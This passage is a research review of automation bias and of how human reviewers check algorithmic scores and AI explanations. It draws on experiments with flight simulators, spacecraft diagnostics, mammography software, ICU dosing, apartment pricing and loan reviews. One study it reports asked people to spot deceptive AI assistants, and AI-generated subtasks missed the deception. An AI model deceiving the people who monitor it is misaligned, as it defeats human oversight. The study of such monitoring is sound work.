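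The right remedy depends on what has gone wrong. The 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it on the wrong cases. People who misjudge how often the AI is right may only need to see its accuracy, while those who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones need a better display or more reason to study the one they have.

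In a newer experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave online participants questions that ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI assistants. They tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest confidence in its answer. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the model broke the question into subtasks, people answered those where its confidence was low, and the model combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

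| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two answers with explanations | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers helped people significantly only when the model was right. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance and note that delegating subtasks did not produce the same imbalance.

The evidence for the imbalance is weaker than it looks. People who saw the two answers did slightly better even when the model was wrong. Their gain was 12 points larger when it was right, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. The subtasks avoided the imbalance mainly because they didn't help whether the model was right or wrong. The screen also showed the model's proposed answer to each subtask, so the subtasks didn't really test the effect of hiding the AI's answers.

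Subtasks failed completely on the questions about deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model might produce subtasks about the gardening advice, none of which involved checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A bank that split up its loan reviews could have the same problem if nobody was assigned to check whether the score made sense.

Xu and colleagues looked at individual questions and concluded that the effort needed to check an answer explained most of the pattern. A suggested answer helped when it gave people something specific to look for in a long text. It did harm on tedious questions, such as long chains of logical conditions. A careful person working alone could answer these, but a suggestion let people skip the work.

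### Scores about the future

People can check whether a path leads out of a maze or whether a meal contains rice, but many real scores are forecasts, which nobody can check at the time, with or without an explanation. Fok and Weld accept this limit, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results carry over to uncertain decisions. This is a serious objection, because the best evidence for the third position comes from tasks unlike those that banks and public agencies face.

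An unpredictable future limits how high q can be in the inequality. Suppose 20 of 100 loan scores turn out to be wrong, but the files contained evidence against only 5 of them. Even a perfect check would find only a quarter of the errors. If catching an error is worth 50 minutes, such a check is worth 0.20 × 0.25 × 50 = 2.5 minutes. An officer who rarely checks may therefore be reasonable in judging that there is little to find.

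But she can still check the facts behind the forecast, such as whether the applicant earns 420 euros a month, even though she can't verify that he will default. An explanation that makes this check quick is useful for the same reason as a highlighted path. It won't help with the fisherman, because his numbers are all correct. Seeing similar past cases might help, but a bank only knows the outcomes of loans it made, so if it has refused most seasonal workers, it has few outcomes to show.

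Reviewers also have trouble learning how often a score is wrong when it is a forecast. The maze participants practiced with immediate feedback, so they had some idea of how much to trust the AI. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a loan was bad, and she will usually never learn that someone she refused would have repaid. If a persuasive explanation leads her to believe that only 3% of scores are wrong, she may never discover that the rate is higher.

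## Whether a displayed score stops people from looking at the original data

A loan officer who mistakenly believes that only 3% of scores are wrong can still catch a bad one if she reads the file. Suppose the screen shows "monthly income 420" and the payslip shows 4,200. She could miss the error because she never opens the payslip, glances at the figure without taking it in, or notices the contradiction but assumes the software is right.

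A reviewer can fail to open the original file, or open it and still miss the error. Writers on automation bias often merge these problems, but a bank would have to treat them differently. Making the payslip easier to open helps only with the first, and a log of opened files detects only the first. Decision times, which experiments with fraud analysts record, are even less informative, because a reviewer can decide quickly by skipping the file or by reading it efficiently.

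Most of the relevant experiments compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't. These experiments can show that a score or an alert makes people neglect other data. To find out whether an explanation makes the neglect worse, researchers need to compare people who see a score and its explanation with people who see only the score.

### Students who stopped watching the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on this in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Half had only their instruments, while the other half also had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were always right, and warned the second group that the computer could be wrong.

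In the task Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, the students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching a map and four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press a button. The computer gave no message for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though a correct instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. There is no baseline for the 65% because the other group received no instructions.

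The computer still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to 84. On the 88 events the computer handled correctly, the totals were 83 and 72, a gain of about 11. On the 12 it got wrong, students with it gave about 6 fewer correct responses. The computer was worth using unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88.

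The joystick task may explain these errors better than blind faith in the computer. The computer announced 94% of events, but students who used it guessed on average that it announced 81%. They overestimated the chance of an error, which should have made checking seem more worthwhile, yet they still didn't check enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

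Skitka also tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, all of whom had the computer. Students made just as many errors of both kinds when they worked in pairs, were told that they must verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" added to each one. Teaching them about the two kinds of error lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, compared with the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Printing "please check the file" under every score would therefore probably not help a bank much.

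Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, though they later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire.

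Both the students and the pilots could see the contrary evidence without opening anything. The published accounts don't report where the participants looked, so the errors could have come from not looking, looking without noticing, or noticing and deferring to the computer.

### Readings hidden behind a click

Researchers in Berlin separated these possibilities by hiding the original data. In their simulator, a student supervises a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an aid sounds an alarm and displays a diagnosis and a suggested response. The student can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading appears only after a mouse click and disappears after ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers can see which readings the student opened.

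Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, gave 23 engineering students the aid in this simulator. On average, the students opened only 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, at the fourteenth fault, 74% of the students followed it. Four in five of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it.

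Students' checking habits also predicted whether they would follow the aid's wrong diagnosis. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later spotted the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. This is good evidence for the simplest kind of neglect, not opening the record. But the study had no group working without the aid, so it can't show how much of the neglect the aid caused.

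The study also tested whether people check the readings more after experiencing the aid's failures. During training, the aid gave one group no alarm for two of ten faults, while the other group was only warned that it might fail. When the aid later missed a fault in the experiment, 80% of the warned group overlooked it, compared with 18% of the group that had experienced missed alarms. That group had also opened more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

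Yet the same group checked diagnoses no more carefully than the other. Bahner and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses but not quiet periods. People seem to lose trust only in the function that failed. An officer who once found gambling debts behind a low score may start reading the files of low-scoring applicants but still accept the reasons the screen gives for a high score.

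### Opening the right data and missing the answer

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used the same simulator. Its first experiment had 56 engineering students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one of three aids that all gave a diagnosis but differed in how much of the repair they took over. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one, and students knew that it could fail.

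Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis of one fault, while only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed that fault. This comparison shows that the advice did harm on that fault. On the other faults, students with an aid were correct nearly 100% of the time, compared with about 91% for those without one.

But 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since people slow down once they notice that something is wrong.

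So in a second experiment, the researchers froze the simulator as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. All 88 students in this experiment had an aid.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them but couldn't report them correctly | not asked | 4 |
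| Had opened them, reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway | not asked | 1 |

Three of the four who couldn't report the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. They may have barely looked at the number, or forgotten it and reported what the aid had led them to expect. Either way, they hadn't used it. By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling what they had checked.

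These numbers are small, but they matter to any organization that audits its reviewers. An auditor reading a log would see that eleven students in the first experiment and five in the second had opened all the right data, and would probably call them diligent. A bank could require officers to open the payslip before approving a score, get full compliance, and still miss the typing error.

The results also fit the view that people check less when checking takes more effort. In the first experiment, students opened 98% of the necessary readings for the faults that were easiest to check. For the hardest faults, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened, they completed 91% of the necessary steps. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair skipped the most steps on those faults, but they were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis.

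Seeing the aid fail once had a lasting effect. In the second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before followed the wrong one at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one at the start. In the groups that worked longest, students who had seen an early failure gradually regained trust in the aid but kept checking nearly everything. A bank could give new officers a similar experience by slipping a few known errors into the scores they see.

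These experiments don't establish a general error rate. The share of students who followed their first wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 74%, even with the same simulator and similar students.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Only one student knowingly ignored the spacecraft readings, perhaps because they clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A faint shadow on a mammogram is easier to explain away. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, while a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

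Twenty British film readers judged 60 cases, half of them cancers, using the X-rays and a paper copy with the software's marks. The researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software had either left unmarked or marked only in the wrong place. When the readers missed surprisingly many cancers, the researchers gave the same X-rays, without the marks, to 19 other readers. Neither group saw an explanation, so this is another comparison of readers with and without a computer's output.

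| Share of cases recalled | With the software's marks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Normal cases without marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

The gap between reading with and without the software is largest for cancers the software didn't mark. Leaving out the six of the 30 cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays hardly changes this gap. Readers recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

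The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the software recalled fewer cases of every type, including cancers it had marked correctly, so they may just have been more cautious about recalling anyone. By a rough estimate from signal detection theory, if they had been only as much stricter about unmarked cancers as they were about unmarked normal cases, they would have recalled about 32% of those cancers, but they recalled 21%. Greater caution could therefore account for more than half of the 25-point gap between the groups, and the rest could reflect poorer detection, differences between the readers, or chance.

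Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked X-rays less thoroughly, or they may have discounted something suspicious, taking the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. The higher threshold fits the second explanation particularly well. Readers also marked the features they found suspicious, but the published comparison of the two groups uses only their recall decisions, which can't show whether a reader overlooked a cancer or noticed and dismissed it.

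Discounting of this kind can be reasonable. The software marked so many healthy areas that an unmarked case was reassuring. All 20 readers had used it in an earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and at least six unmarked normal cases. It was sensible for them to learn that an unmarked case was probably normal. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and the researchers had not told the readers about the change.

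Some readers seem not to have noticed that the software was missing far more cancers than in the earlier trial. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four said it had missed the same proportion, and five said its marks had been more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

In the earlier trial, however, fifty readers judged 180 cases both with and without the marks, and the marks had no significant effect on the share of cancers they caught or of healthy women they called back. When the software makes its usual number of mistakes, any harm from the cancers it fails to mark may be small, or may be offset by the cancers it helps readers find.

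### Where intensive-care doctors looked

Eye tracking can show whether people look at the record even when they don't have to click on anything. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19 intensive-care doctors who wore camera glasses in a simulated hospital room. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers all 38 doctors in the same experiment, half of whom had usable eye-tracking data.

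Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They could examine a mannequin, read a paper chart and watch a monitor before choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Then a large screen showed an AI's recommended doses along with four explanations, including the patient data that had counted most and the most influential past cases. The researchers had made up all the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were dangerous over- or underdoses.

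The doctors handled the dangerous advice fairly well. They said they would stop the AI from giving the doses automatically for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they said they would either stop the AI or ask for a senior colleague's opinion.

Doctors also looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe scenarios. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation got an average of 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small for a study of this size to establish. Festor and colleagues also report that doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

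The doctors had just read the chart and chosen a dose, so they could reject an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own, without going back to the chart. Rereading it would matter more if the doctor had misread it. Surprising advice could then be a clue to the doctor's own mistake, but the eye tracking gives no sign that doctors used it that way. The blink rates suggest that the doctors had not generally lost interest in the record. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, chart and monitor, compared with 24 while looking at the AI's output.

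The study is a weak test of the explanations. For a given patient, the doctors saw identical explanations whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so the explanations couldn't show what was wrong with a dangerous dose, and doctors lost little by ignoring them. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found no relation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how much they looked at it, which is another reason to distrust ratings of usefulness.

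Every doctor saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't compare advice with and without them. It compares advice with no advice only in that each doctor chose a dose before seeing the advice and again afterward.

### Whether the explanation adds to the neglect

The experiments with gauges, spacecraft, mammograms and sepsis patients support the claim that a score or an alert can draw attention away from the original data. None of them varied whether people saw an explanation, so they don't show that adding reasons or feature values draws away more attention, as De-Arteaga and colleagues feared it would for the Allegheny hotline.

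Some experiments include the right comparison but measure how much advice influences people, not how much of the original data they read. Nagendran and colleagues describe one, by Shafti and colleagues, in which people without medical training received good, poor or no explanations with an AI's advice. The advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, and the quality of the explanation didn't seem to matter. Perhaps people took the presence of an explanation as a reason to stop checking, but they could also have been more influenced by the advice and still read everything.

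The screening experiment by Lane and colleagues comes closer to answering this question, because it logged mouse clicks both with and without written reasons. But the correlation it found between clicks and overrides can't show whether the reasons made people search less.

Feature displays raise a slightly different problem, because they can show information without recommending anything. A 2001 study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarize, is a partial analogy. One aid showed whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended how to respond. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots with either aid did worse than pilots with none, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. The aid that recommended an action did more harm. A panel that only displays information can therefore also mislead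 people if they accept it instead of checking the evidence themselves. However, the pilots' aids reported a conclusion about the ice, whereas a feature display can show a raw value that an officer can compare directly with the file.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with good, poor or no explanations. To test whether people neglect the original data, researchers would also need to log what participants open and ask them afterwards what they saw, as the Berlin group did. They would also need to show some participants the advice before the record. The intensive-care doctors had finished reading the chart by the time the explanations appeared, so the explanations could hardly have kept them from it. The risk of neglect is much greater for a loan officer whose screen opens on the score, with the file one click away.

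## Whether reviewers notice strange, wrong or missing inputs

A loan officer who never opens the payslip might still catch the typing error, because the panel shows "monthly income 420" beside a request for 12,000 euros, which looks odd. So a feature display could expose an error even to someone who reads nothing else, but only if people notice strange values in plain sight.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

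The largest test of this used apartment prices. In four experiments with 3,800 online participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its distance from the subway, and how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. Most people also saw a model's predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the eight facts or all of them, and whether participants could see its formula. The two-feature formula was

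price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

This rule is reasonable for ordinary apartments, but it goes wrong when there are more bathrooms than bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. That is nearly double the $816,000 it would give the same apartment with one bathroom.

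In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then priced ten more ordinary apartments and, at the end, two strange ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group estimated the prices without a model.

The formula helped people understand the model, and those who saw the two-feature version guessed its predictions best. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

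| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of showing the formula, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the rest of the US | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before hearing of the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Without the warning, less correction (p < 0.001); with it, no significant difference (p = 0.996) |

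Showing the formula did fairly little harm. The published statistics for the first experiment imply that it left people's prices about $37,000 closer to the model's $1.5 million, or about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much participants' answers varied). The gap was about a third of a standard deviation in the second experiment and among people in the fourth who got no warning. The prediction itself also misled people, since every group with a model priced the strange apartments higher than the group without one, whether or not they saw the formula.

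The results for the other strange apartment were mixed. This real one-bedroom with two bathrooms had sold for about $650,000, and the model predicted $1.1 or $1.2 million, depending on the version. In the first two experiments, showing the formula made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's price. Yet in a further analysis, people who saw the formula gave estimates further from the real price. These findings are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the two prices gets closer to the real one by the same amount that it moves away from the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that two bathrooms may not have been strange enough to matter.

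These experiments test one of the four sources of error. The inputs are correct, but the model gets an unusual case wrong, as happened with the fisherman. Participants might also have thought the three bathrooms were a typing error, but they had no floor plan to check.

The experiments compare a display of all eight feature values with the same display plus the model's formula. Since everyone saw the feature values, the experiments don't test whether it is better to show or hide them. The formula works much like a feature attribution because it shows how much each bathroom adds to the price. The experiments also test Rudin's proposal to use models simple enough to work through by hand, since a two-line formula is about as simple as a model gets. Evidently, people who can reproduce a prediction won't necessarily question it.

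The formula still helped the researchers, who saw from the $350,000 coefficient that extra bathrooms would cause a wrong prediction and designed the trap around that. A bank's developers could look for weaknesses in the same way before any officer uses the score.

### Too many numbers or a convincing reason

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, making those busy reading coefficients less likely to notice the odd combination of rooms. An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments fits this idea: the group that saw the full eight-feature formula had the most information and did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments.

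They also considered anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. People who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed it would predict a lower price. That low guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and showing people the formula still did harm, so anchoring on this guess can't be the whole explanation.

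In the fourth experiment, a red message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the price more and nearly eliminated the gap between those who saw the formula and those who didn't. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, some of the gap may have remained (p = 0.10).

This supports the overload account, but the formula may instead have persuaded people by giving them a reason for the high price, namely that the apartment has three bathrooms and each is worth $350,000. The warning drew attention to the layout and also asked people to take it into account in their estimates, so it could have worked either by weakening that reason or by helping people notice the layout among the other information. If the amount of information were the main problem, the eight-feature formula should also have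 done more harm than the two-feature one on the three-bathroom apartment, but the first experiment didn't establish such a difference (p = 0.07).

If officers are overloaded, a bank should remove numbers from the screen. But if the explanation is persuading them, a shorter one could be just as harmful.

Software could reduce overload by selecting what to show. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyzes algorithms that pick out a few features of each case for a person to consider, instead of giving a prediction. The theory distinguishes sophisticated readers, who take account of how the algorithm chooses features, from naive readers, who learn only from the features they see. For example, if the software highlights whatever is unusual about an applicant, a sophisticated officer can infer that everything else is fairly ordinary, but a naive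 one can't.

Warnings about unusual cases are simpler, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to produce them. Such a warning would probably help the fisherman, whose pattern of income is rare among borrowers, and it might also catch an income of 420 euros. But it would have done little about the false zeros in Allegheny, because families with no earlier referrals are not unusual. Reviewers can discover a wrong value that looks normal only by comparing it with other information.

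### Deciding before seeing the model

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard there was a model. They then saw its predictions beside their original estimates, which they could revise. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the inflated price about as much as people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that looking at each apartment without the model first made people more likely to notice a strange layout.

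The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the warning, because participants were not randomly assigned to estimate first or last. In the third experiment, they also practiced less, did not guess the model's prediction, and could still see their own estimates on the screen. Any of these changes could have removed the difference.

In a pilot study, people priced one apartment, saw the model's price for it, revised their estimate, and moved on to the next. Those who saw the two-feature formula soon began giving first estimates that were closer to the model's price before they saw it. They had probably learned how much a bathroom raised the model's price and started to price apartments the same way. An officer who always decides first may also gradually start to judge cases as the model does, repeating its errors, and then her first decision is no longer an independent check.

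*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Singh, 2025) describes an experiment on house prices with 288 people that separates two kinds of learning. People can learn from a model, which changes how they judge cases on their own, and they can learn about it, which changes how much weight they give its advice. Catching errors depends mainly on learning about the model. Learning from it can get in the way if people learn its mistakes.

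### Everyone who was 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted false values in the data, whereas the apartments were strange but accurately described. The participants were 11 people who worked on machine learning at a large technology company. Each received a set of census data, a model that used it to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools that chart how a model uses each feature. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the person's real age with 38, the average. People often fill in missing values this way, and here it led the model to associate being 38 with a high income.

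The chart for age therefore had a spike at 38, and the researchers asked every participant about the relationship between age and income. Only four of the 11 noticed a problem, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same category. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had built in, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

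Some participants saw the spike and explained it away. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with the chart, and reported complete confidence. The two agreed only because both contained the false ages. Similarly, a loan officer who checked the 420 on her screen against the bank's database would find no discrepancy if someone had typed 420 there too, and would have to look at the payslip to catch the error.

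In a follow-up survey, Kaur and colleagues showed 197 people with machine learning experience either the correct charts or charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model about as ready for use as people who saw the correct charts did. Overall, only 18% of participants rated its readiness low. More experienced participants tended to give lower readiness ratings.

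Of these studies, this one is the most similar to the typing error, but the false values were in the model's training data, so they could distort many people's scores instead of one person's. The participants were also model builders, not case reviewers. Every participant had a tool, so the results don't show whether the charts made the false ages easier or harder to find.

### Cues that the model should have ignored

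A model can also learn from something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built models with this fault. For example, they pasted a tag onto the training X-rays of children in one age group, and the model learned to assign almost any X-ray with the tag to that group. As in the apartment experiments, the inputs are correct but the model uses them wrongly.

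They then asked 200 people to rate whether models that identify dog breeds were ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some models were sound, while others relied on an irrelevant cue. The researchers told only one of two groups that such cues might be present. Everyone saw the models' predictions, and most people also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

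| Shown with the predictions | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know about the cue, because none led them to reject the faulty models. That seems a little harsh, since people who saw heatmaps or concepts rated the faulty models a point lower than the sound ones, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. A rating of 3 means undecided, and an undecided reviewer might ask someone to investigate. Still, only people who knew about the cue and were shown the importance of named concepts rejected the faulty models.

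Prior knowledge matters because a heatmap can show that a model relies on a tag only if the viewer looks at a picture that has one, and a list of concepts includes the tag only if somebody thought to add it. The researchers also measured how similar the explanations for sound and faulty models were, and found that heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the model wasn't using it. A reviewer who trusted the heatmaps would raise many false alarms. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the methods performed poorly even when the researchers tested for it directly.

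*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. But its evidence is a computed score for how well an explanation separates faulty models from sound ones, and a busy person might not notice the differences that the score measures.

### Nonsense reasons for a sound dose

Sometimes the explanation itself is faulty. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested an AI's dose recommendations and explanations with eight clinicians in China, half of whom had three years' experience or less. The clinicians chose insulin doses for hospital patients, first with only the patient's data, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and a list of the factors behind it. The average gap between their doses and an expert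 panel's fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation added. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant.

For ten further tests, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that factors appeared with the wrong effects, and experts confirmed that the shuffled versions made no medical sense. The clinicians still saw the AI's recommended dose but didn't know that the researchers had altered the explanations. The AI helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for the junior clinicians.

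The measure doesn't show whether the juniors believed the nonsense, because He, Ying and colleagues scored benefit by combining the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence in it. A junior doctor who noticed that the reasons were absurd and became less confident could lose points for a sensible reaction. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the result is suggestive at best. The experiment also falls outside the four sources of error, since the researchers corrupted the reasons and not the patient data or the dose. In another experiment, researchers showed random explanations to fraud analysts and measured performance more directly.

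None of these experiments randomized whether working reviewers saw a wrong feature value. The facts about the apartments were correct, the machine learning workers all saw the false ages, and the clinicians had accurate patient data. The experiments show that people often overlook or excuse odd things on a screen, but not how many officers would catch the 420 if it were displayed, compared with officers who saw only the 17.

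### Practice at finding mistakes

People might notice more faults if they had practiced looking for them. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review alone, then saw an AI's verdict with ten words highlighted as its reasons, and judged the review again. The AI was right 80% of the time.

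Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise. They read eight more reviews, said whether the AI was right about each one, and fixed highlights that seemed wrong. After each review, they learned what they had missed. The researchers hoped this would teach people to tell good advice from bad.

| People who did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 67% | 63% |
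| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the exercise, people took less of the AI's good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice. The only clearly significant change was a fall in their accuracy. Tiredness may explain part of that fall, since these figures compare the same people earlier and later in a session that lasted about 51 minutes.

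The exercise may have led people to think the AI was worse than it was, because the AI was wrong half the time in the exercise but a fifth of the time in the real task. A bank that trains its officers by slipping known errors into their scores would need to keep those errors about as rare as real ones, or tell officers how common real errors are.

Catching an error also depends on whether people can check their suspicions. The students in the Berlin spacecraft simulator who saw the aid fail early kept checking its diagnoses, and they could open readings that showed whether a diagnosis was right. Someone who doubts an AI's verdict on a hotel review can only reread the review. For most people, the fake reviews were therefore close to the fourth source of error, where nothing available to the reviewer shows that the score is wrong.

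### Telling people what the model doesn't know

When the model lacks a relevant fact, nothing on the screen looks strange. The officer has to realize that the score doesn't account for the employer's letter and then adjust for it by the right amount.

Information that the AI lacks can help reviewers more than its score does. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, last revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions, background information that the AI didn't have, or both. The background information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

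People are not very good at combining the two. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked online participants to forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants sometimes knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. The researchers found that people tend to use a fixed average,

final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast,

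with the same weight w whether or not they have extra knowledge.

Someone who gives equal weight to their own forecast and an algorithm's can rely on the algorithm too little in one case and too much in another. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, and a shop manager using the same public facts would predict 120. The algorithm is usually better at this, so the best forecast is 100. If she averages the two forecasts, she gets 110, which is too far from the algorithm's. Now suppose she also knows that a competitor is about to close, which will add 40 sales. Her own forecast rises to 160 and her average to 130. The best forecast is now 140, because the algorithm's 100 leaves out the extra 40 sales, so her average is too close to the algorithm's forecast.

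In the experiment, this habit raised forecasting errors by 20% to 61%. Telling people which features the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. In another experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut errors by 34%.

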